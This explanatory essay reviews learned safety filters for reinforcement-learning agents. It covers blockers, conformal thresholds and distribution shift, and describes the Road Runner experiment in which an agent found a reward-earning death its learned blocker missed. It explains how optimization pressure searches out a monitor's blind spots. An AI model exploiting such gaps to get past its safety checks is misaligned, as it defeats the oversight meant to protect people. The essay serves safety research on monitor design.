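# Policies That Steer into States Where Learned Safety Filters Stop Working

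## What a learned safety filter does and why optimization finds its errors

A learned safety filter is a trained model that checks what another system is about to do and blocks or replaces the actions it classes as dangerous. Engineers have built such filters for walking robots, simulated games and language models. The filter learns from examples, so it is reliable mainly in situations that resemble them. The system it monitors is usually produced by optimization, which changes the situations the filter encounters. As a result, a filter that performed well in testing can often be wrong in use. This can happen by accident or because the dangerous actions that the filter wrongly allows earn more reward.

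Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a robot's position and speed. It takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase total reward. These terms also apply to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers medical questions. The question is the state, the answer is the action, the reward increases with helpfulness, and a false claim counts as a safety violation.

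Trial and error is harmless in a video game but may not be elsewhere. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nobody wants a surgical robot to try all possible behaviors to see what works. One option is to let a policy learn or act while a separate filter rules out the worst actions.

### The filter loop

Control engineers divide a safety filter into three parts, which the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists as a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The policy proposes an action, and the monitor computes a number for the current state and that action, roughly a safety margin. If the margin is large enough, the action goes through unchanged. If it is too small, the intervention scheme sends a different action with the help of the fallback policy, which is designed only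 to keep the system safe. The environment then moves to a new state and the loop repeats.

Designers differ on what to send instead. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) separates action replacement, which uses the fallback's action, from action projection, which looks for a safe action close to the proposal. Some filters do both. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the nearest action that its learned monitor accepts, in a fixed number of small numerical steps, and uses the fallback if it finds none. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same loop to language-model agents, where the usual guardrail only refuses. Its filter replaces an unsafe action with one that steers the agent back to safety.

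The monitor has to detect danger while the fallback can still prevent a failure. A car heading for a wall on ice may already be unable to stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) therefore describes the ideal filter as the one that prevents every future failure while leaving the policy as much freedom as possible. Such a filter provably keeps the system safe if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor. However, the proof assumes that the monitor is correct, and a learned monitor is an approximation.

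The literature uses several names for filters. A *blocker* learns to imitate a human's decisions to step in. A *safety critic* is a learned function that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk of future failure. It becomes a filter when combined with a threshold. A *shield* uses a model of the environment to check actions against a formal safety rule.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a general version of the problem that these filters address. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his setup, an agent acts over a series of episodes, and each episode yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle,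 which might simply be a quality-assurance analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. It should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible ones that we could fairly expect the agent to handle.

The oracle can evaluate invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The two measures of an algorithm are its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no failure occurs.

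With unlimited oracle calls, a developer could in principle solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment, adding any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until no catastrophes occur. This is impractical because the search grows exponentially. Christiano proposed adversarial training as a substitute, in which a second learner plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. He did not expect this to work on its own.

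His model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader objected that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, some environment produces the forbidden outcome no matter how the agent acts. The assumption therefore requires either an oracle that also judges the agent's decisions or limits on what the environment can do.

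A learned filter approximates the oracle and is fast enough to run at every step. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how well a verdict about one situation carries over to another, a question Plaut and colleagues later studied theoretically. In their model, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff of each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step therefore has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. The theory assumes that the mentor's advice transfers between similar situations, with a loss of safety no greater than some constant times the distance between them. Even under this assumption, they proved that in general an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause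 a catastrophe.

But they also found that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could master in a world without catastrophes, then the agent's rate of asking for help and its shortfall against the mentor both go to zero over time. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. Many learned filters also rely on similarity between states, but they cannot ask a mentor for help.

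### Misses, false alarms and what a test can show

A learned monitor typically outputs a risk score, and the filter blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A *miss*, or false negative, is a dangerous action that the filter allows, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, is a safe action that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In an invented example with 1,000 dangerous frames and 100,000 safe ones, a threshold of 0.5 gives 20 misses and 500 false alarms, while a threshold of 0.1 gives 4 misses and 6,000 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. A miss might kill someone, but a robot that halts on 6% of safe frames would get little work done.

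Changing the threshold cannot fix some misses. If a dangerous state scores 0.001, lower than most safe states, any threshold low enough to catch it also blocks nearly everything else.

If a filter has no misses in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is at most about 3/n. With a miss rate of p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a given reaction, the rate is probably below 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against reading "zero events" as proof that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how hard the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

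For a filter, 20,000 frames without a miss put the limit at about 1 miss in 6,700 frames. But if only 40 of those frames were dangerous, the filter could still be missing about 7% of dangerous frames. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups, by age or sex for example, and there too a small group gets a loose limit. Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so 20,000 of them amount to far fewer independent trials. The limit holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the frames.

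### What happens when the policy moves

Write P(x) for how often the situation x occurs in the test data and Q(x) for how often it occurs when the policy is running. Let m(x) be 1 where the filter misses and 0 elsewhere. The miss rate in the test, counted over all frames, is

e = Σ P(x) m(x).

The miss rate in use is the same sum with Q in place of P. Multiply and divide each term by P(x):

Σ Q(x) m(x) = Σ (Q(x)/P(x)) P(x) m(x) ≤ w · e,

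where w is the largest value of the ratio Q(x)/P(x). The miss rate in use is thus at most the tested miss rate times the largest ratio between the two distributions. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive this inequality for classifiers in general. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces the assumption of a bounded ratio to work by Cortes and colleagues in 2010. The argument needs a given situation to be a miss under both distributions or under neither. It also needs P to be above zero wherever Q is. If the policy reaches situations that never occur in the test distribution, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound at all.

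Pagnoni and colleagues present the inequality as good news, since a learner can make up for a modest w with a reasonable amount of extra data. For safety filters, however, w can be large. Suppose a filter misses every time in some blind region that holds one millionth of the test distribution. A 20,000-frame test has about a 2% chance of including even one frame from that region, so the filter almost certainly passes with no misses. If a policy then spends 1 frame in 500 in the region, the ratio there is 2,000, and the miss rate rises by the same factor, from one in a million to one in 500. At ten frames a second, misses go from about one every 28 hours to one every 50 seconds. The new rate is about 13 times the upper limit that the test with no misses seemed to support.

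A tester would need about 3 million frames from the original distribution for a 95% chance of sampling such a region at least once. About 1,500 frames from the new policy would give the same chance, but the result no longer applies once the policy changes again.

The bound is a worst case. The exact increase is the average of the ratio over the missed situations, so a policy that shifts heavily toward situations where the filter works does no damage. But small changes in behavior can compound into large ratios. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a sequence of 100, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence.

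### Drift, selection and search

What decides whether a policy ends up where the filter is wrong? There are at least three routes.

In *drift*, the policy or its surroundings change for reasons unrelated to the filter's errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes an image system whose developers collected calibration photos in the morning but used the system in the afternoon, when the light was different and more people were eating lunch. These changes don't specifically favor images the system gets wrong, so how much harm they do is a matter of chance.

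*Selection* causes problems when several options have noisy risk estimates, because the option with the lowest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too low. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of a supermarket checkout lane, which tends to be slower than you expected because you chose it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options have the same true risk and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be too low by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 options, it will be too low by about 3.2. An optimizer that compares thousands of actions using a learned risk estimate has this problem at every step. The same problem arises when choosing among whole policies. Prinster and colleagues point out that taking the most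 aggressive candidate that still looks safe favors candidates whose estimates understate their risk.

Statisticians can partly correct this problem with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls noisy estimates back toward what is typical of the group. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler and a second team both used this method, working independently. It helps when someone knows how noisy each estimate is, but it does little about an estimate that is badly wrong and looks precise.

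*Search* happens when a policy is rewarded for the outcome that the filter is meant to prevent. Spam works this way. The sender profits from each message that arrives, so when the mail filter stops one wording, the sender tries another until one gets through. A policy in training can do the same without intending to, because blocked attempts get no reward, attempts that slip through do, and the training algorithm makes rewarded behavior more likely. One gap in the filter is enough, as with the Road Runner agent that found a way to die that its blocker missed. Search is the worst of the three routes because it raises the ratio Q/P exactly where the misses are, and keeps raising it as long as there is reward to collect.

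### Two kinds of uncertainty

A filter would be much safer if it could detect when it was in a situation it hadn't learned to judge. Researchers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. You may give even odds in both cases, but only the second uncertainty can be removed, by looking in a dictionary. Epistemic uncertainty is the warning sign for a filter because it should be high in *out-of-distribution* situations, meaning those unlike the training data. Some filters built on learned simulators use it directly and treat unfamiliar states as unsafe.

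The common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is *ensemble disagreement*. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes training several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points. The hope is that the networks agree where the data constrain their predictions and disagree elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, the ensembles showed higher uncertainty on inputs from categories absent from the training data.

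The theory behind the distinction is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words to mean too many different things. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this depends on where the data come from. In his construction, all the training data lie in one region, and a hidden coin flip fixes the correct answer in another. No amount of data from the first region carries any information about the coin, while one sample from the second reveals it. If a small share of the samples comes from the second region, n samples still reveal almost nothing about the coin unless that share is around 1/n or more. The blind region above has a millionth of the data, which is 50 times too small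 a share for a set of 20,000 frames. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

### Thresholds from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and the guarantee holds however poor the underlying model is. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the designer sets aside calibration data that the model never saw in training and scores each item, giving higher scores to strange or badly predicted ones. With n scores and an error level α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 scores and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a new item is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance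 of exceeding the threshold.

Which error this controls depends on the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an outlier detector calibrated on clean data, where the 5% limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, a designer can collect 99 dangerous frames, rank them by the filter's risk score and block everything at or above the 5th smallest score. A new dangerous frame of the same kind then gets through at most 5% of the time. But dangerous frames are hard to collect, and limiting misses to one in a thousand takes at least 999 of them.

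The guarantee is also an average, so all the errors may fall in one group of cases. If a policy moves entirely into the 5% of dangerous situations that such a filter misses, the ratio Q/P is only 20, but the filter misses every dangerous situation the policy enters.

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration data and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A changing policy breaks this assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a car and a pedestrian. The car's planner keeps clear of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path, and conformal prediction sets the zone's radius from recorded walks. But people cross differently in front of a slow car than in front of an accelerating one. A new radius changes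 the car's plan, which changes how the pedestrian walks, so the recorded walks no longer represent the pedestrian's behavior. The paper proposes changing the plan in limited steps and widening the radius each time by the most that the step could alter the pedestrian's path. This method needs a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and it makes the car more cautious than the data alone would require.

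Another fix is to reweight the calibration data by the ratio Q/P, so that cases the new policy meets more often count for more. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the guarantee when the ratio is known, though a few heavily weighted cases may determine the threshold. Prinster and colleagues instead use the reweighting to constrain the new policy. They start from an old policy with a known safe record and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action, choosing the loosest limit at which the risk estimated from the reweighted old data is still acceptable. As a result, the new policy can never take an action that the old one had no chance of taking.

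## The Road Runner agent that found a death its blocker missed

In one of the earliest tests of a learned blocker, an agent training on the Atari game Road Runner found a way to earn extra points by dying, and the blocker didn't stop it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe. Their method, human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), starts with a person who watches the agent and blocks its worst actions. A network learns to copy that person's decisions and then takes over. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), had used blocking to keep the agent's paddle under a speed limit in a Pong-like game.

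### How the scheme works

At first the person acts as the filter. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing such actions. The system stores every state and action, and whether the person blocked it.

Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. They then paused the game and trained a convolutional network, a common type of network for images, to predict their decisions from the screen and the proposed action. This network, the blocker, oversaw the agent for the next 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. It stayed in place permanently but was not trained further after it took over.

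To set the blocker's threshold, the authors suggest starting with a value so low that the blocker stops many safe actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the game. They wanted the blocker to catch every catastrophe they had collected, but they had few examples, with only 120 in the Pong data. Even if they had kept all 120 out of training and the blocker had caught every one, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 2.5%.

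The replacement action was always "up" in Pong, and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot. Road Runner has no single safe action, so the agent had to keep choosing, with a penalty for each blocked choice, until the blocker accepted one. The blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had a move, even when every action looked dangerous.

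The experiments used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, meaning those that a change of course just beforehand prevents. Losing a point in Pong usually doesn't qualify, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Even easily avoidable failures are common in agents trained only for score. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and found that every agent they tested broke 24 of them. One was a rule against overheating a gun, which an agent can obey by briefly not firing.

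### Pong and Space Invaders

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the HIRL experiments designated certain outcomes as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents trained under HIRL caused none and still learned to play well.

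The Pong blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training, including some with a different network design and one that used a different learning algorithm. It stopped every attempt by a "catastrophe loving" agent, which had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the agent had earned those rewards in a modified game, and ordinary Pong gives no reward for being in the zone. The agent tried to go there because of its earlier training, and nothing in its new training rewarded it for finding a gap in the blocker.

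Pong also gives a blocker few chances to miss, since the danger depends almost entirely on the paddle's height and direction. Evans's talk slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, show the blocker's scores over one game of about 1,000 frames. The human overseer had always stepped in early, so the training data had no frames with the paddle less than 20 units from the zone. The blocker still blocked every "down" move at those distances, though with declining scores, so a situation can be new to a blocker without causing a miss. It also blocked most of the "up" moves there, which were safe.

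Space Invaders came closer to failing. The agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe from further penalties. It therefore produced no examples of shots at the other two barriers, and collecting enough of them would have taken an estimated 70 hours of human labeling. Starting some episodes with the agent in the center or on the right solved this problem. Otherwise, the blocker would have taken over with no examples from those two barriers.

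### A profitable way to die

In Road Runner, a bird eats birdseed while a coyote chases it. In the experiment, losing a life on Level 1 counted as a catastrophe, which the bird can easily avoid by running away. But an agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of the level, where it scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents discover this "score exploit", and a good blocker should stop it.

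The blocker seemed to work at first. Early in training the death rate was very low, apart from a few spikes. The blocker had failed in those cases too, but the agent's reward dropped, so training did not reinforce them. After 16 million frames the death rate rose again, almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker was still preventing the usual exploit, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it.

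The agent found this death by searching, and did not need to know anything about the blocker. The paper describes the process as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In preliminary runs, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier version of the blocker.

With no oversight, the agent averaged 0.005 deaths per frame, or one every 200 frames. With the failed blocker, it averaged 0.002, or one every 500 frames. The second average includes both the quiet early period and the later exploit, so it understates the death rate by the end. The researchers then reviewed the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled ones, and retrained it. The rate fell to 0.0001, or one death every 10,000 frames. This is 50 times lower than with no oversight, but it still means about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

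### Unfamiliar position or bad labels?

The blocker may have failed because the agent moved to a part of the screen that the blocker had never learned about, but Saunders and colleagues are cautious about this explanation. They write that the position, which looks different from others, "presumably fooled" the network. The repair they describe was to correct labels on the frames they already had, without collecting new ones from the corner, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

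I can't be sure of the cause from this, and neither could they.

The wrong labels may have trained the network to score some fatal situations as safe, in which case the position's novelty hardly mattered. Or they may have left its danger scores imprecise, but good enough in ordinary positions, so that it failed only when the position was also unusual. The retrained blocker may also have had gaps in other places, which the new agent didn't happen to find. Some deaths may not have been misses, because a bird trapped in a corner might have no safe move left, and the blocker always let the lowest-scoring action through.

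Three checks would help to separate these explanations: looking up the old blocker's scores on the fatal frames, counting how many of the corrected labels came from near the corner, and retraining several times with and without the corrections. The paper reports none of them. The experiment does establish that the agent found a gap that increased its reward and that better labels closed most of it.

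Label errors are also hard to catch with an ordinary test. If the same person labels the training and test frames, a blocker that copies that person's mistakes is scored as correct. The researchers looked for errors by reviewing whole episodes and by checking individual frames where the blocker disagreed with the label. In his slides, Evans suggests that overseers should block well before an action becomes dangerous, which leaves room for human error and may make the rule easier to learn. *GAINS* (2026) treats inconsistent human interventions as a source of uncertainty and tests whether a network that predicts a range of possible returns can capture it.

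### Why a penalty alone is not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalizing catastrophes makes blocking them unnecessary. A person blocked their baseline agent's catastrophic actions at the start, but afterwards the agent received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a large penalty. The baseline caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games.

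The likely reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to forget what they learned about situations that no longer appear in their training data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe the cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, its recent experience contains fewer examples of it. The network forgets that the action that caused it is bad, so the agent tries the action again, gets the penalty, and relearns to avoid it.

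Saunders and colleagues checked this in Pong by counting how often the HIRL agent proposed catastrophic moves after it had mastered the game. The normal agent, which picks its moves partly at random, did so 0.012 times per episode. The rate rose to 0.079 when they removed the randomness, fell to 0.003 when they switched off learning but kept the randomness, and was zero when they did both. While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

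A blocker that no longer learns cannot forget in this way. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a short conference version that leaves out Road Runner, gives this as the reason HIRL avoids the problem. But it also meant that the Road Runner blocker could not learn from the deaths in the corner, however many there were.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a "fear model" that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It stores dangerous and safe states separately and draws half of its training examples from each group, so it can keep learning without forgetting the dangerous ones. The agent's learning target is reduced by λF, where F is the estimated chance and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the fear model is accurate, the penalty lowers the agent's average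 reward by at most λε. However, the fear model learns from catastrophes that have happened, so it can't make training free of them.

### What the watching costs

The time a person must spend labeling is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

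The person needed so little time because a new agent blunders constantly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent like that would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock. A blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the agent is more careful or catastrophes are harder to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from, and the authors estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch them.

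The Road Runner exploit appeared after 16 million frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person watching from the start would have needed about 148 days to see it. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that if some situations arise only late in training, either the human has to watch the whole time or something has to detect the new situation and bring the human back.

Handing over to a blocker does save human time, but how much is uncertain. The conference version reports that labeling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that watching all 5 million frames would have taken 125 hours. At the same speed, it would have taken 500 hours. The difference may come from how frames were counted, since the agent acted only on every fourth one.

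The 2017 paper lists several ways to reduce the human labor, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early or calling the human only near unfamiliar states. Later researchers have also asked people to label imagined accidents. In simulated driving, a simpler option is to make training short enough for a person to supervise all of it. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), training took about 65 minutes, and the human overrode the agent on roughly 7,759 of 30,000 steps. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) reports a session of nearly 50 minutes, with the human in control for 27% of the steps. With a person supervising throughout, neither method needs a blocker during training.

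### Later tests of the scheme

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combines a blocker with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward. A planner tries out random action sequences in this model and takes the first action of the best sequence. An ordinary policy then starts its training on the planner's successful runs. A human blocks dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker trained on those steps takes over. The paper counts catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water.

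| Training method | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Dynamics model | 49 | 100 |
| Dynamics model with blocker | 7 | 22 |

In both worlds, the dynamics model alone prevented more catastrophes than the blocker alone. An agent that learns faster proposes fewer dangerous moves, so it depends less on the blocker.

The water grid also shows that a blocker can score well on a test and still let many catastrophes through. After 1,000 steps of human labels, the blocker trained on the ordinary agent's data caught 96% of dangerous moves in a held-out test, yet catastrophes fell only from 188 to 157. An unchanged 4% miss rate could account for the 157 if the agent proposed around 3,900 dangerous moves. The blocker trained on the planner's data caught 100% in the test, but 22 catastrophes still occurred. Either the test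 contained too few dangerous moves to reveal the misses, or the agent later reached situations unlike those in the test. Prakash and colleagues note that it is very hard to train a blocker for states the agent has never encountered.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Atari experiments. The closest thing to a replication is *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which rebuilt HIRL as a baseline for five simulated control tasks. HIRL kept a puck safe when it could stop immediately before a forbidden area, but not when its acceleration was limited so that it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. HIRL also failed with a robot arm and in two tasks with a four-legged walker, although it had far fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm without a blocker.

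This supports the original paper's warning about catastrophes that are not locally avoidable, but the labeling made the problem worse. To save time, Xu and colleagues marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe, so the blocker had no examples of approaching it too fast to avoid it. Their method compensates by simulating several steps ahead in a learned dynamics model and running the blocker on each predicted state. If the blocker rates any of these states as too dangerous, a planner takes over. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks, as long as the simulation ran far enough ahead.

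They also kept labeling to between three and five hours, at about 0.1 seconds per label. They hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent so that it would not learn to avoid them too soon, and sometimes started it next to the obstacle. Both tricks lower ρ and are harmless in a simulator, but they would be hard to justify with a real car.

Another follow-up, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), found that agents can fail dangerously in new environments even after performing perfectly in the training ones. A blocking classifier reduced catastrophes in new grid worlds but also stopped the agent from finishing some tasks.

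None of these follow-ups recreated the incentive that made Road Runner difficult. Hitting an obstacle or falling into water earns the agent nothing, so training doesn't push it to look for gaps in the blocker. The results are evidence about drift and about dangers that need early action, but they provide little evidence about agents searching for such gaps.

Work on real robots has since moved toward interveners that keep learning. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a module trained in advance, rather than the operator, to decide when to step in, and the module acts when the robot has been stuck for a while. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), trains the intervener alongside the policy. The intervener can let the policy act, guide the arm back toward a demonstrated path, or run a scripted routine. At regular intervals it has to leave the policy alone for a while, which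 gives it fresh evidence of what the policy can do.

Across five tasks with a robot arm, the policy succeeded 89.67% of the time, and humans intervened in 0.77% of training, compared with 54.03% for a standard method that relies on a human operator. But this intervener learns from task reward, with small penalties for giving help, and is meant to get the robot unstuck. Lin and colleagues left safety to a person who could take over at any time.

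## Showing a human imagined accidents before the agent acts

A blocker learns only about dangers that someone has watched happen, and these happen less often as the agent becomes more careful. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed simulating the accidents instead. Its method, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), generates short clips of behavior in a learned simulator for a person to judge. The agent starts acting only when the person is satisfied with what the system has learned.

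ReQueST trains a reward model rather than a blocker. The reward model is a network that scores states for both progress and danger, and the agent picks actions that lead to high scores. Giving a dangerous state a high score is worse than failing to block it, because the score gives the agent a reason to go there.

### From simulator to deployment

The method has five steps:

1. Record actions and their results in the real environment, and train a simulator on the recordings.
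2. Use optimization to construct an informative trajectory inside the simulator.
3. Ask a person to label each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the simulator and the reward model.

In the 2019 experiments, a program that knew the right answers stood in for the person. The simulator for the most complex task, a car racing game, learned from random driving, which would be dangerous with a real car. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe human demonstrations instead, and a later 3D version used them.

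The ideal query would be the one whose answer improves the final agent the most, but finding it is computationally infeasible. ReQueST uses four substitutes:

- Maximum uncertainty: trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees the most.
- Maximum predicted reward.
- Minimum predicted reward.
- Maximum novelty: trajectories far from those the person has already labeled.

For each of them, the optimizer looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

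J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the chosen objective, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is zero, the optimizer can produce things that could never happen. If it is very large, the clips are believable but may not be informative.

### Why search for the extremes

Maximizing predicted reward in the simulator mimics what the agent will later do in the real environment. If the reward model mistakenly predicts high reward for some behavior, the optimizer is likely to find that behavior before the agent acts, and the person can label it correctly.

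This happened in a 2D navigation task with a goal and a trap. The first demonstrations started in the lower left corner and went up and to the right to reach the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted higher reward even further up and to the right. The first reward-maximizing queries therefore landed in the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labeled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal.

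Minimizing predicted reward exposes the opposite error, in which the reward model rates a safe state as terrible. It also supplies examples of dangerous states, which ordinary data often lack. In the racing game, leaving out these queries hurt the results more than leaving out any other kind, because the car rarely left the road unless the optimizer made it do so.

Neither search is guaranteed to find a hazard that the reward model scores as neutral. The maximizing search will find it only if it lies on the way to something with a high score. Finding the rest depends on the uncertainty and novelty queries. In the navigation task, dropping the uncertainty queries hurt performance, but dropping any other single type did not.

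In the final navigation test, the agent started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods were limited to human feedback on places the agent had visited in training, so their reward models never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This was an easy case for ReQueST. The researchers had written the simulator by hand and set λ to zero, so a query could jump to any point on the map. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. In the racing game, where the states were images, ReQueST did best when every query had to follow the simulator's predictions exactly. Queries without that constraint were hard for a person to interpret.

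### Apples, cliffs and red blocks

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a first-person 3D world. The agent's task was to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined an ordinary learning agent's reward, so moving them was a way to tamper with it.

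Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere while avoiding the danger. They produced about 15,000 trajectories for training the simulator.

Judging the imagined clips took only another 10 hours. A contractor watched 50-frame clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers trained a reward model on these and then optimized 200 more clips against it, 100 for high predicted reward and 100 for low.

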